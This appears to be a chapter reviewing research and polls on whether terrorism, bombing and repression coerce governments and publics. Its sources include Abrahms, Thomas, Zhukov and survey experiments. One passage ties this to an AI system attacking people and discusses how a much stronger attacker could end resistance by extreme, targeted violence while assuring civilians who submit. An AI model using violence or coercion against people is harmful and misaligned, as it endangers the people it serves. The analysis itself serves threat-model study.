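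None of these samples compares rebels who use terrorism with rebels in similar wars who do not. Virginia Page Fortna made that comparison for civil wars in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015). She found that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win outright or reach a negotiated settlement, but their wars tended to last longer, so terrorism may help a movement survive without helping it win. She defined terrorism narrowly, as mainly indiscriminate attacks on civilians in public places, and under that definition no rebel group in sub-Saharan Africa used it.

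### Civil wars in Africa

Thomas used a wider definition and reached the opposite conclusion. She studied 106 African rebel groups active between 1989 and 2010 and coded 45 of them as having used terrorism. For each month a group was fighting its government, she recorded whether the two sides held formal talks and how many of the group's demands the government met, at least in part. She graded each concession from 0 to 4 and used only the larger ones in her main test.

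She then compared each month's talks and concessions with the number of successful terrorist attacks in the month before. Each extra attack raised the odds of talks by about 16 per cent. With her other variables held at their averages, the predicted chance of talks was 30 per cent after a month without attacks and about 88 per cent after a month with 20. Governments also made concessions at almost twice the rate after a month with ten attacks as after a month with none.

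Abrahms had suggested that terrorism might win an organization only what it needs to keep going. Thomas therefore ran the test again on political concessions alone, leaving out demands about security, food and supplies. The effect was smaller but still clear, with ten attacks raising the rate of political concessions by roughly 56 per cent.

The estimates for very violent months rest on little data. The average was about one attack every three months, so the figure of 88 per cent comes mostly from a curve fitted to calmer periods. Talks are also easier to obtain than the outcomes that Abrahms counted, because a government can meet the rebels, concede several points and still refuse the main demand.

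Thomas explains her result by arguing that when rebels can kill people who cooperate with the government, and the government can't stop them, civilians have a reason to turn to the rebels for protection. The government may also retaliate indiscriminately and lose supporters. Her example is Boko Haram in Nigeria, which in August 2013 killed 44 people at a mosque whose worshippers were thought to support the government. That year the army killed about 200 civilians while pursuing the group through the town of Baga. Boko Haram's recruitment grew, and the government repeatedly offered to talk.

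In this account, the government concedes because it is losing control of its population. It may do so even if the rebels' promise to stop is no more believable than before, and the people they attack do not necessarily unite against them. Many of those people can also change sides, which the residents of a Moscow apartment block could hardly do. That may be why terrorism looks more useful inside civil wars than outside them. The 2012 study left out the long civil wars where Thomas's explanation is most likely to apply.

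Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of terrorism. Thomas counts violence against any non-military target as terrorism, and the most frequent targets in her data are civilians and government officials or property. Abrahms classes attacks on police and diplomats as guerrilla war, so some of the attacks that win concessions in her data might count in his as evidence that guerrilla war works.

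### The selection problem

Groups that choose to attack civilians may differ from other groups in ways that would make them fail anyway. Suppose there are 100 strong groups and 100 weak ones, and that strong groups win 30 per cent of the time and weak ones 5 per cent, whatever they attack. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the weak groups mostly attack civilians, because they can't reach soldiers, but only 20 per cent of the strong groups do. The groups that mostly attack civilians would then win 10 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, even though the choice of target had no effect.

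The groups that mostly attack civilians are then 80 weak ones, of which 4 win, and 20 strong ones, of which 6 win, so 10 per cent of them succeed. The groups that mostly attack soldiers are 20 weak ones, of which 1 wins, and 80 strong ones, of which 24 win, so 25 per cent of them succeed. Attacking civilians seems to cut the chance of success by more than half, although in this example it has no effect.

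Krause argues that weakness does explain the poor record. He measures a group's strength by the size of its membership, and says that once researchers control for size, the debate "disappears". Abrahms answers that many studies have controlled for size, as well as the group's age, outside support and use of suicide attacks, and that terrorism still lowers the odds of a bargain. He also points to research on public opinion and to laboratory experiments, which do not depend on comparing one group with another.

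His answer depends on how accurately researchers measure strength. In the example above, suppose that researchers judge a group's strength correctly 80 per cent of the time. Among the groups that they label strong, those that mostly attack civilians win 17.5 per cent of the time and the others 28.5 per cent. The correction shrinks the false gap only from 15 points to 11. Membership figures for secret organizations are probably not very accurate.

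A movement may also turn to attacking markets and buses in its last years, after it has lost its bases and its best fighters. Researchers cannot tell that the losses came first if they have only one figure for the group's size and one for its usual target. They would need data on how its strength changed over time and when it began to attack civilians.

Abrahms argues that terrorism does not help groups grow, and asks why terrorist groups have so few members compared with groups that avoid the tactic. One answer is that small groups are the ones that choose terrorism, and his own comparison is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

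Differences in aims can also create a misleading gap in success rates between the two kinds of group. In the 2006 study, 5 of the 14 objectives of groups that mostly attacked military targets were territorial, compared with 3 of the 28 objectives of groups that mostly attacked civilians. The groups that attacked civilians sought things that no group on the list obtained. The 2012 study controlled for the scale of the aims, so this objection is weaker there.

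Lists of attacks may also leave out threats that succeeded, because a government that takes a threat seriously might give way before the first bomb. The lists would then over-represent the governments most determined to refuse, which would make all violence look less effective than it is. This bias would explain why attacks on civilians do worse than attacks on soldiers only if governments gave way in advance more often to threats against civilians.

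Selection can also make terrorism look more effective than it is. A group that can carry out 20 successful attacks in a month is probably strong, and governments talk to strong groups. Thomas controlled for strength, but only on a four-step scale from "much weaker" than the government to "stronger", which is too coarse to show a group's growth from month to month. A group that expected talks might also attack more beforehand to improve its position, and comparing each month with the one before would not correct for that.

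Failed attacks could help show whether governments respond to a group's activity or to the damage it does. The Global Terrorism Database, Thomas's source for attacks, also records bombs that went off early or that the police found in time, but she left these out. If governments offered talks as often after failed attacks as after successful ones, they would seem to be responding to the group's activity. Weaker groups probably botch more attacks, so failure is not pure luck, but failed and successful attacks would still be more alike than months with attacks and months without.

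### States that bomb civilians

Weakness is a less likely explanation when the attacker is a state with an air force. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape separated punishment, which hurts civilians to make their government give in, from denial, which destroys the forces the government needs to hold what it is defending. He concluded that punishment rarely works, and that when bombing does coerce a government, it works through denial.

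Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested this statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using air campaigns from 1917 to 1999. They found that bombing was more likely to succeed when it exploited the target's military weakness, and that civilian vulnerability made no clear difference.

These results resemble the contrast between guerrilla groups and civilian-centric ones, but they can be explained without assuming that anyone misjudges the attacker's aims. In the previous section's condition for complying, c < (t − a)P, denial lowers c, which is what the target loses by conceding. A government that is about to lose a province anyway gives up little by signing it away. Punishment leaves the province as defensible as it was, so conceding it would be as great a loss as before. Attacks on soldiers could therefore win more than attacks on civilians even if both had the same effect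 on the target's view of the attacker.

States select their targets too. Alexander Downes argued in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that states mostly attack civilians when they are desperate to win a long and costly war, or when they want to annex the land the civilians live on. A state that bombs cities out of desperation is already doing badly in the war, so some of its failures would have happened without the bombing. If a state wants to annex the land, the people under attack are right to think that it wants them gone.

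Cases where bombing seemed to work are just as hard to interpret. On 14 May 1940 the German air force destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The Dutch army surrendered within a day, but it was also losing on the ground, and nobody knows how much longer it would have fought. Japan surrendered in August 1945 after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Schelling treated as coercion aimed at the leaders in Tokyo. But the Soviet Union had also attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and Pape attributed the surrender mainly to Japan's military position.

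Assurance mattered in the Japanese case as well. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, which promised the loser very little. On 10 August, after two atomic bombs, the Japanese government offered to accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his authority. The American reply did not promise this, but it did not rule out his remaining on the throne, and Japan surrendered a few days later.

### A level of violence that ends resistance

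Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that government violence provokes more resistance at low and moderate levels but ends it at extreme levels.

The argument assumes that civilians want above all to survive. The government and the rebels each need their help, and each tries to make helping the other side more dangerous. The government usually knows less about who supports whom. If three of every four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government must fire three times as many bullets to hit as many of the other side's supporters. Most of its bullets hit other people, but firing more of them still raises the risk of helping the rebels, so the government can use more violence to make up for having less information.

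The rebels can match each increase in government violence with more of their own until they run short of people and weapons. Once the government uses more violence than they can match, helping them becomes more dangerous than helping the government, recruits stop coming and the rebellion falls apart. Civilians may choose the government's side even if it has killed more innocent people than the rebels have.

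Zhukov tested this first on Chechnya, using reports collected by the Russian human rights organization Memorial. He sorted 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence between 2000 and 2012 by district and month. Governments use more force where they face more trouble, so he weighted the observations in a way meant to remove the influence of measurable local conditions. He then estimated how many rebel attacks followed each level of government violence in the next month.

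In his smooth-curve model, the average district had fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one again after 250. A second model, allowing a sudden break, put the turning point at 187 operations a month. Few districts came near that point. The average was 17 operations a month, and the highest was 346.

The estimated turning point of 187 is imprecise. Just below it, the second model predicts 297 rebel attacks a month, although no district in the data ever had more than 64. The smooth curve also fits the district data slightly better than the second model. The rise and fall deserve more trust than this estimate because they appear in both models. The data mix arrests and targeted killings with shelling and air strikes, so they do not isolate the effect of harming civilians.

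In a 2009 study of Chechnya, Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Rebel attacks fell more in the shelled villages, which counts against a general rule that hurting civilians always provokes more violence.

Zhukov then looked for the same pattern in 71 countries, using four datasets of violent events. With the smooth curve, in 60 to 94 per cent of the countries, depending on the dataset, opposition violence first rose and then fell as government violence increased. In 4 to 12 per cent it only rose. He acknowledges that this comparison corrects less rigorously for the fact that governments choose when to use force.

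He thinks many cases in which repression seems to backfire involve governments that stopped below the threshold. Some lacked the soldiers and ammunition to go further, and law or public opinion held others back. Governments that know who their opponents are need less violence to suppress them. In the smooth-curve model, governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold at about 5.7 standard deviations above the monthly average level of violence, against 11.5 for the rest.

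These limits matter for the argument about attacks on civilians because most of the evidence for it comes from attackers who were weaker than their targets. An armed group that bombs a few markets each year does not come close to destroying a state's ability to resist, so its target can act on its outrage. A much stronger attacker could inflict so much violence that it no longer stiffened resistance, and the record of armed groups provides almost no evidence of how people would respond then. An AI system that attacked people might be weaker than its targets or much stronger.

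Even a stronger attacker needs to assure civilians that they will be safe if they submit. In Zhukov's account, civilians submit to the stronger side because submitting is safer than resisting. If that side killed people regardless of what they did, they would have no reason to submit, and resistance would end only once the attacker had killed or captured everyone able to resist. An attacker with good information can punish only the people who resist, which gives everyone else a reason to believe that complying will protect them.

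An attacker that becomes stronger over time might also have to pass through the levels of violence that provoke the most resistance, and so would one that escalates slowly to see how people respond. Zhukov notes that neither side knows the other's limits in advance. If both did, they could agree on terms that reflected those limits and avoid the fight.

Zhukov argues that a government that wins this way has to keep its police state, because resistance can return when the pressure eases. He uses this to explain why violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s, after two centuries in which Russian and Soviet governments had disarmed and deported its people.

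Kahn, in a draft chapter on the lethality of armed groups, proposes a different relationship between killing and success, in which groups do best at moderate levels of killing. On this hypothesis, a group that kills few people gives its target little reason to negotiate, while one that kills very many makes the target determined to eliminate it. That is plausible for groups too weak to defeat a state, because more killing makes the state hit back harder without weakening its ability to do so.

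### The missing belief

None of these datasets records what the target believed about the attacker's aims, so they cannot show which of the reasons in the previous section led a target to refuse.

Hezbollah accounts for two of the three successes in the 2006 study, although it openly wanted to destroy Israel. Abrahms lists that as one of its three aims and codes it as maximalist. Israel still withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000. Perhaps Israelis judged Hezbollah by its attacks on soldiers and discounted what it said. Or perhaps they believed that it wanted to destroy them, but thought they would lose little by leaving a strip of Lebanon and would not become much easier to destroy. If the second explanation is right, a target can concede even to an attacker that it believes wants to destroy it.

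Nigeria's offers of talks to Boko Haram raise the same question, since the group wanted to replace the Nigerian state with an Islamic one. The government may have thought some of the group's members would settle for less, or it may have wanted only a pause in the attacks. To find out, researchers would need to know what officials and voters believed about the group's aims before and after its attacks. Abrahms looked for evidence of this kind in his case studies of Russia, the United States and Israel.

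## What targets believed after attacks in Russia, the United States and Israel

Abrahms used opinion polls to study what the public believed in Russia, the United States and Israel. For each country, he compared what the attackers said they wanted with what the public thought they wanted, and looked at whether the public would concede anything. By his criteria, a supporting case needs an attacker with limited aims and a target that focuses on the damage, infers from it that the attacker has maximalist aims, and refuses concessions for that reason. He did not choose the countries at random, so cases that meet these criteria can show that this process happens, but not how often. Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, a letter to the journal that published his article, praised his research as a "plausibility probe" but offered a fourth case that did not fit.

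### Russia

About 70 per cent of Russians opposed the first Chechen war, but 73 per cent supported the army's advance in the second, although Chechen leaders wanted an independent state in both. During the first war Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to more fighting by two to one. After the 1999 apartment bombings that margin reversed, even when pollsters warned respondents that federal forces would suffer heavy losses.

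These polls leave little doubt that Russian opinion hardened, but there is less evidence about what Russians thought the Chechens wanted. After the bombings, only 15 per cent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. Abrahms has no matching poll from the first war and relies on two scholars who judged that Russians then saw the Chechens as fighting for national liberation or in self-defence. In a September 2000 poll, Russians were almost twice as likely to say that the motive was to kill Russians, bring Russia to its knees, destabilize the country, frighten its society or bring chaos as to say that it was independence. This comparison sets five answers against one, and not all five are maximalist aims. A group that wanted only independence would also try to frighten Russian society, because coercion works through fear.

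In polls from November 2002 and January 2003, Russians liked the idea of land for peace but distrusted the Chechens because of the terrorist acts. Chechen gunmen had seized a Moscow theatre in late October 2002, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas that Russian forces used to end the siege. Many respondents may have been thinking of the theatre, so their answers link attacks on civilians with distrust but don't show that the distrust began with the apartment bombings.

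The contrast between the two Chechen wars also holds only if the first was a guerrilla war. But in June 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev led a raid on Budyonnovsk, a town in southern Russia, and held more than a thousand people in its hospital, demanding an end to the war. More than a hundred people died, many of them when Russian troops tried to storm the building. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then negotiated with Basayev by telephone, partly on television, and agreed to a ceasefire and talks. The ceasefire did not last, and in January 1996 another Chechen group took hostages at a hospital in Kizlyar, in neighbouring Dagestan.

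Abrahms acknowledges that the apartment bombings were not the first terrorist attacks on Russian civilians, but treats them as a turning point after which civilians became a primary target. That describes the two campaigns fairly. Still, if attacks on civilians lead people to believe that the attackers want to destroy them, Budyonnovsk should have had that effect on Russians. But most Russians kept opposing the war, and the government made its large concession fourteen months after the attack, once the guerrillas had retaken Grozny, the Chechen capital.

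Basayev announced his demand, and Russians could follow the bargaining on television. But nobody made a demand in connection with the apartment bombings, so the public could not tell what concession would end them. An attacker that makes no demand may be more likely to seem maximalist.

Russians also had reasons for distrust that predated the bombings. The Khasavyurt accord had given Chechnya de facto independence. Over the next three years Chechen gangs kidnapped people for ransom, and in August 1999 Basayev and the Saudi-born commander Khattab led fighters into Dagestan, where they proclaimed an Islamic state. Abrahms reports that Russia scholars widely agree that the Chechens' objective stayed the same, and he thinks others have exaggerated their links with foreign jihadists. That may be true of the Chechen government, but not of the men who invaded Dagestan. Russians had seen one concession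 fail to bring peace, so they could expect another to fail without inferring anything from the bombings.

Leaders also shaped what people believed. Nobody has established for certain who planted the bombs, though fewer than 10 per cent of Russians believed that the security services had framed the Chechens. Abrahms replies that the public's belief is what matters. But that belief came largely from the Kremlin, which quickly blamed the Chechens. The attacks alone could suggest that somebody wanted to kill Russians, but people needed the government's accusation to conclude that Chechens did.

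Vladimir Putin, who became prime minister in August 1999 and president soon afterwards, called the Chechens "terrorists" and began describing the campaign to restore Russia's territorial integrity as a campaign against terrorism. Abrahms treats his words both as an influence on the public and as evidence that Putin himself inferred the attackers' aim from the damage. After September 2001 Putin compared the apartment bombings to the attacks on the United States, which helped him to seek closer relations with the West. Russians who opposed closer relations made the same comparison, which is a little evidence that the public was not just following him.

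### The United States

From 1998, al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden, consistently and publicly called on the United States to withdraw its troops from Saudi Arabia and the rest of the Persian Gulf, and to stop supporting wars that killed Muslims. He also wanted it to end its alliance with Israel and its support for governments in Muslim countries, such as Saudi Arabia's. He denied attacking American values, and said that people who claimed otherwise were confused or lying.

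Few Americans attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to these grievances. In a Pew poll ten days later, about one in five agreed that unfair American dealings with other countries might have motivated the attackers, and 70 per cent rejected the idea. This question mixes motive with blame, because someone could think that troops in Saudi Arabia had provoked al-Qaida without thinking it unfair to station them there. An Ipsos-Reid poll avoided the problem by asking whether American foreign policies were "partly the reason", and only 15 per cent agreed. In a Harris poll taken between 19 and 24 September, more people said the terrorists were motivated by America's democracy, freedom, values or way of life than by American interference in the Muslim world.

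President George W. Bush described his reasoning in terms close to those of correspondent inference theory. He said that Americans had seen "the true nature of these terrorists in the nature of their attacks". When people were afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted them to stop flying, and when the economy shrank, he said the terrorists had wanted the economy to stop. Abrahms points out that al-Qaida had said almost nothing about these subjects, so Bush probably inferred the aims from the effects.

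Bush reasoned in the same way about an attacker he could not identify. In October 2001, when someone was sending letters containing anthrax, a reporter asked him whether they were connected with 11 September. Bush replied that he had no direct evidence, but that both series of acts were "motivated to disrupt Americans' way of life". The FBI later concluded that the sender was an American army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. This is the best evidence in the three cases that a leader inferred an attacker's purpose from the damage alone, and his inference was probably wrong.

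Bush told Congress in the week of the Harris poll that the attackers hated American freedoms, so it is harder to tell whether respondents reached that conclusion themselves or repeated what they had just heard. They had heard much less from al-Qaida. Abrahms notes that major Western journalists did not consistently publish excerpts from its statements until 2004. He says that Americans ignored al-Qaida's rationale, but many may never have come across it. The polls therefore do not show that people would still have inferred maximalist aims if they had known the demands well.

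Some of al-Qaida's aims were maximalist. The first demand in an open letter to Americans, circulated under bin Laden's name in November 2002, was that they embrace Islam. The letter also condemned their morals. Abrahms uses al-Qaida as an example of a target misreading an attacker's limited aims, but he takes no position on whether the group would have stopped if the United States had met its 1998 demands, or simply moved the violence to another place or cause. If the violence would have continued, Americans were right to doubt that a concession would end it, even though they were wrong about the attackers' reasons.

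Abrahms judges Americans' willingness to concede by what their government did, and cites no poll on whether they would have granted any of the demands. The United States increased its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold and drew closer to the rulers of Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. But it also withdrew several hundred troops from Saudi Arabia, which had been bin Laden's best-known demand. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have complied fully, because the region mattered too much to it. He doubts only that it would have aggravated al-Qaida's grievances so systematically if Americans had believed in them. So the American case provides good evidence about the inference but very little about its effect on bargaining.

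### The first intifada

The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising in the West Bank and Gaza that began in December 1987, seems an unlikely example because it was mostly unarmed. About 15 per cent of the demonstrations were violent, and most of the violence was throwing stones at soldiers. Palestinians killed twenty Israeli civilians in just over three years. The groups that rejected a two-state solution had little control over the uprising. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which took it over, recognized Israel within its pre-1967 borders and renounced terrorism.

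Israelis saw the uprising as much more threatening. In polls, 80 per cent called the Palestinians' methods "mainly violent", and 93 per cent said the uprising targeted civilians as well as the army. In December 1990 the Guttman Institute, an Israeli research organization, found that 85 per cent thought its purpose was to "cause damage and injury", while 15 per cent thought it was to express protest. Sixty-six per cent thought the uprising's target was the existence of Israel, and 34 per cent thought its purpose was to liberate the West Bank and Gaza.

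The result on Israel's existence is stronger evidence than the result on damage and injury. The answer about damage and injury describes what stone-throwers do more than what they hope to achieve by it. People may have believed that the Palestinians were causing damage in order to protest, but the percentages suggest that they had to pick one answer. The question about Israel's existence asked about the final aim, and it is the clearest measure in the three cases of whether targets inferred maximalist goals.

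Edy Kaufman analysed the Guttman data and found that Israelis who saw the Palestinians' methods as mainly violent were more likely to think the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel, regardless of political affiliation. Abrahms considers this compelling evidence that the violence shaped the belief.

The causation could run the other way, because someone already convinced that Palestinians want to destroy Israel is more likely to see a thrown stone as an attack than as a protest. Suppose that 66 of 100 Israelis held this conviction before the uprising and never changed their minds. If 59 of them call the methods mainly violent, and so do 21 of the other 34, the total is 80, as in the poll. Then 74 per cent of those who see mainly violence (59 of 80) think the aim is to destroy Israel, compared with 35 per cent of the rest (7 of 20). This split is hypothetical, but it fits both real totals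 and produces a strong correlation even though the uprising has changed nobody's belief about its aim.

Controlling for political affiliation accounts for only one source of these beliefs. Abrahms mentions two others that scholars have suggested: Palestinian leaders were inconsistent about the uprising's aims, and violence reminded Jews of earlier threats to their survival. The poll's date also matters, because by December 1990 the PLO had sided with Saddam Hussein, who had threatened that spring to burn half of Israel.

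Polls repeated over time are better evidence, since a fixed conviction can't rise and fall with the number of attacks. Throughout the 1990s the Jaffee Center, a research institute in Tel Aviv, asked Israelis what the Palestinians wanted. The most common answer was that they wanted to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population, and the share of Israelis who gave it peaked when terrorist attacks were more frequent. Since 1994 another Tel Aviv centre has asked whether the Palestinians are viable partners for peace, and attacks have made Israelis more likely to say no.

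But the groups responsible for many of those attacks, Hamas and Islamic Jihad, did reject Israel's existence. Abrahms himself distinguishes the limited objectives of the first intifada from the maximalist objectives of the Palestinian terrorist organizations. Israelis who concluded that the bombers wanted to destroy their country were right, though some may have been wrong to attribute that aim to Palestinians in general.

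The belief did not prevent concessions either. In September 1993 Israel signed the Oslo accords, which accepted the principle of land for peace, less than three years after two-thirds of Israelis had said that the uprising threatened their state's existence. Abrahms attributes the accords to American pressure and Israeli worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population, and argues that terrorism lowered support for giving up territory. It may have, but the Jaffee Center's surveys found that support for a Palestinian state grew among Israeli Jews over the 1990s. Attacks could have slowed that growth without stopping it.

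### Israel before and after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages. By July 2024 Israel's war in Gaza had killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. That month the *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint survey by PSR, a Palestinian research centre in Ramallah, and Tel Aviv University, asked each side what the other was trying to do. Among Israeli Jews, 66 per cent said the Palestinians' aim was genocide and 27 per cent said it was to conquer the land and expel the Jews. Palestinians gave almost the same answers about Israel, with 61 per cent choosing genocide and 27 per cent conquest and expulsion.

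The pollsters offered only two milder answers (PSR and Tel Aviv University, 2024). Among Israeli Jews, 4 per cent chose conquering land without expelling anyone, and 3 per cent chose self-defence to regain security. Respondents could not choose freeing prisoners or ending the blockade of Gaza as the attackers' aim. The question was also about Palestinians rather than Hamas, which had planned the attack.

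Pollsters have asked other questions repeatedly since 2016, when The Forward's *Slim Majorities of Israelis and Palestinians Want Two-State Solution* reported the early figures on trust. These allow a comparison of opinion before and after the attack:

| Share who agree (per cent) | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews who support a two-state solution | 53 | 34 | 21 |
| Palestinians who support a two-state solution | 51 | 33 | 40 |
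| Israeli Jews who say Palestinians cannot be trusted | 68 | 85 | 86 |
| Palestinians who say Israeli Jews cannot be trusted | 89 | 86 | 94 |

Distrust among Israeli Jews had already risen before the attack and hardly changed after it. Their support for two states fell by about 3 points a year from June 2016 to December 2022, then by 13 points in the next 19 months. At the earlier pace it would have dropped to about 29 per cent, so perhaps 8 of the 13 points go beyond the existing trend. The attack is the obvious explanation for the extra drop, though those months also include the first year of a government that opposed a Palestinian state.

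Changes in support for individual parts of a peace package suggest why Israeli Jews hardened their views. Between 2022 and 2024, their support for mutual recognition, with an end to all claims and a Palestinian promise to fight terrorism, fell by 22 points to 41 per cent. Support for international guarantees fell by 10 points to 35 per cent, but support for demilitarizing the Palestinian state fell by only 3 points, to 44 per cent. They lost more faith in promises than in a physical limit on Palestinian weapons, as one would expect if the attack had made assurances less credible. Support for some other terms also fell little, but it had little room to fall. Only 11 per cent had backed the proposal on refugees in 2022.

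Palestinian support for two states rose while Israeli support fell, although each side attributed almost the same aims to the other. Palestinian support rose by 10 points in the West Bank and 2 in Gaza, so the change does not simply track how much people had suffered. Accepting two states is also a different kind of concession for Palestinians, because it would give them a state they don't have. Even so, a population can become more willing to settle while believing that its enemy intends genocide.

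Israeli Jews were less opposed to a settlement than the 21 per cent suggests. When PSR and Tel Aviv University asked them to choose between a regional war and a regional peace that included a Palestinian state, 55 per cent chose the peace. The pollsters also asked half the sample about possible Palestinian commitments. Support for the full package was 25 per cent at first, but 57 per cent said continued security cooperation would make them more likely to support an agreement, and 60 per cent said the same of a Palestinian promise to remove incitement from textbooks. People who are more likely to support an agreement may still oppose it, so these figures probably overstate the change. But they suggest that many people who attributed the worst aims to Palestinians would still respond to better assurances.

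Abrahms suggested in 2006 that people become less inclined over time to infer an attack's aims from its effects, because Russians and Americans had later become more willing to reduce their countries' influence in Chechnya and the Muslim world. Israeli opinion has recovered very little. In Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026), 24 per cent of Jewish respondents supported two states in July 2026, compared with 20 per cent in a separate survey by the university in November 2025. In the July survey, only 29 per cent supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, and 12 per cent thought negotiations would bring peace in the coming years.

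But people who refuse talks may still accept other dealings. The Geneva Initiative (2026), which campaigns for a two-state agreement, found in the same month that 48 per cent of Israelis wanted to continue civilian and security cooperation with the Authority and 32 per cent did not.

Hamas is hard to fit into Abrahms's theory because its aims went far beyond ending an occupation. According to Prospect, Hamas declared in November 2023 that it intended to repeat the attack until it had destroyed Israel. Israelis who believed the attackers wanted to destroy their country therefore did not need to infer it from the damage. That belief was much less accurate about Palestinians as a whole, 40 per cent of whom supported two states in the 2024 poll.

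Israelis also interpret Palestinian aims according to their politics. The Pew Research Center found that 73 per cent of Israelis on the left think the Palestinian people are committed to lasting peace, compared with 26 per cent on the right. In the 2024 poll, 8 per cent of young Jewish adults supported two states, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 55 and over. PSR and Tel Aviv University attribute the gap to young people being more religious and having grown up without peace negotiations, under governments that campaigned against a Palestinian state. In a policy brief, PSR (2024) traces the decline in support for two states on both sides to the collapse of American-led talks in 2014, and argues that majorities would follow their leaders into serious negotiations. If so, leaders had shaped much of the response before the attack.

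### What Spaniards inferred after Madrid

Rose and Murphy's counterexample is the Madrid train bombings, after which the government's account failed. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, ten bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people. The bombers were a jihadist network that wanted Spain to withdraw its troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. Because they attacked civilians, Abrahms's theory predicts that Spaniards would think the bombers wanted to destroy Spain. Yet by the next day newspapers across the country were reporting that many people connected the attack with Iraq. In a poll by the Elcano Institute, a Spanish research organization, 49 per cent thought that withdrawing the troops would make Islamist attacks less likely. Rose and Murphy conclude that much of the public had correctly recognized that the bombers' aim was limited.

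The poll asked about the effect of withdrawal, which is only indirect evidence of what people thought the bombers wanted. About half of Spaniards did not expect withdrawal to reduce the risk. But a bargain depends more on what people expect a concession to achieve than on what they think the attackers want, and after the bombing a large share of Spaniards thought that a concession would make them safer.

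In his reply, Abrahms accepted that Spaniards had not changed their view of al-Qaida's aims, and attributed this to the strength of their existing beliefs. Before the attack, 90 per cent had rejected the prime minister's claim that taking part in the Iraq war made Spain safer from terrorism, and Spanish deaths in Iraq had been front-page news. He argued that Americans before 2001 and Russians before September 1999 had known little about their attackers, so they inferred the attackers' aims from the consequences of the attacks.

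This explanation fits the United States better than Russia. In his original article, Abrahms relied on Russians having understood during the first war that the Chechens wanted only independence. If Russians held that belief firmly, they should have kept it after the bombings, as the Spaniards did. If they knew too little to hold it firmly, the first war is a poor baseline for measuring how much the bombings changed their minds.

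Ordinary inference would also produce the Spanish exception, because Spaniards who were already confident of the bombers' aims had good reason to change their minds very little. In the earlier example, maximalist groups were six times as likely as limited ones to attack civilians, so one attack raised the chance that a group was maximalist from 20 to 60 per cent. If the public had put that chance at 2 per cent beforehand, the same attack should have raised its estimate only to about 11 per cent.

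Spain's leaders kept blaming the Basque group ETA for the bombing after learning that Islamists were responsible, because admitting this would have invited the charge that their foreign policy had contributed to the attack. The opposition offered the public another explanation, and many voters already distrusted the government. In Russia and the United States, the government's account of the attackers faced much weaker competition. Where leaders presented the attackers as bent on destruction, much of the public agreed. But an attack that looks like an attempt to destroy a country also gives its leaders a reason to describe it that way, so researchers cannot tell from these cases how much the attack itself shaped public belief and how much the leaders' description did. To find out, they would have to vary the violence while keeping everything else that people hear about the attacker the same.

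## Survey experiments on violence and perceived aims

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story in which an attacker makes the same demand but behaves differently. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics, age and existing suspicions, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the attacker's conduct.

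### Hostages alive and hostages killed

In *The Credibility Paradox*, Abrahms (2013) had a national sample of American adults read a story in which a group takes some Americans hostage. It demands that the government free the group's imprisoned leaders and promises to lay down its weapons in return. Some respondents read that the group did not hurt the hostages, and the others read that it killed them.

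According to Young, respondents who read about the killings were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23 per cent more likely to believe that the group would keep its weapons after its leaders went free. Young does not say whether these are percentages or percentage points. If 40 per cent of the people who read about unharmed hostages believed that the group would keep its weapons, an increase of 23 per cent would raise the figure to 49 per cent, while an increase of 23 percentage points would raise it to 63 per cent.

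On either reading, the killings made respondents think worse of the group's aims and its promise, as the second and third steps of Abrahms's argument require. Increased demands cannot explain this change, because the group's demands stayed the same in the story.

Groups that kill captives may really be more extreme on average than groups that spare them, in which case the respondents were not biased. The killings presumably also made the group's threats more believable, and the two results do not show whether fear rose by more than trust fell. Both results also concern beliefs, which do not determine whether someone supports concessions. Someone can doubt that a group will disarm and still want to free its leaders, or trust it completely and refuse out of anger.

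Young adds that Americans' answers may reflect how they came to see terrorism after September 2001, so the same story might have a different effect in another country. Both versions begin with a kidnapping, so nobody in the experiment judged a group that had shown it could attack and then held back. A commenter under Young's post suggested testing this, citing a 1995 incident in which Chechen fighters directed journalists to a container of radioactive material that they had planted in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park but not detonated. Such a group might make its threat more believable without making its promise less believable.

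### A death that nobody intended

In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) asked whether harm can harden a target's resolve without changing its view of the attacker. They call this increase in resolve provocation, and use Pearl Harbor to illustrate its possible causes. Japan's attack may have put American honour and reputation at stake. It may have taught Americans something about Japan's ambitions, the kind of explanation Abrahms offers. The deaths may have made people want to win so that the losses would not be wasted, which is known as sunk-cost reasoning. Or Americans may have been willing to fight all along, and the attack only gave them the occasion.

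In one survey experiment, an online sample of Americans read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among those who read that the Chinese had attacked, 64 per cent were willing to use military force to back up American claims, compared with 40 per cent of those who read about no attack. The first group would also accept more economic loss, more military casualties and a greater risk of war. Both groups answered the same questions about the same dispute, so reading about the attack must have made people more willing to fight.

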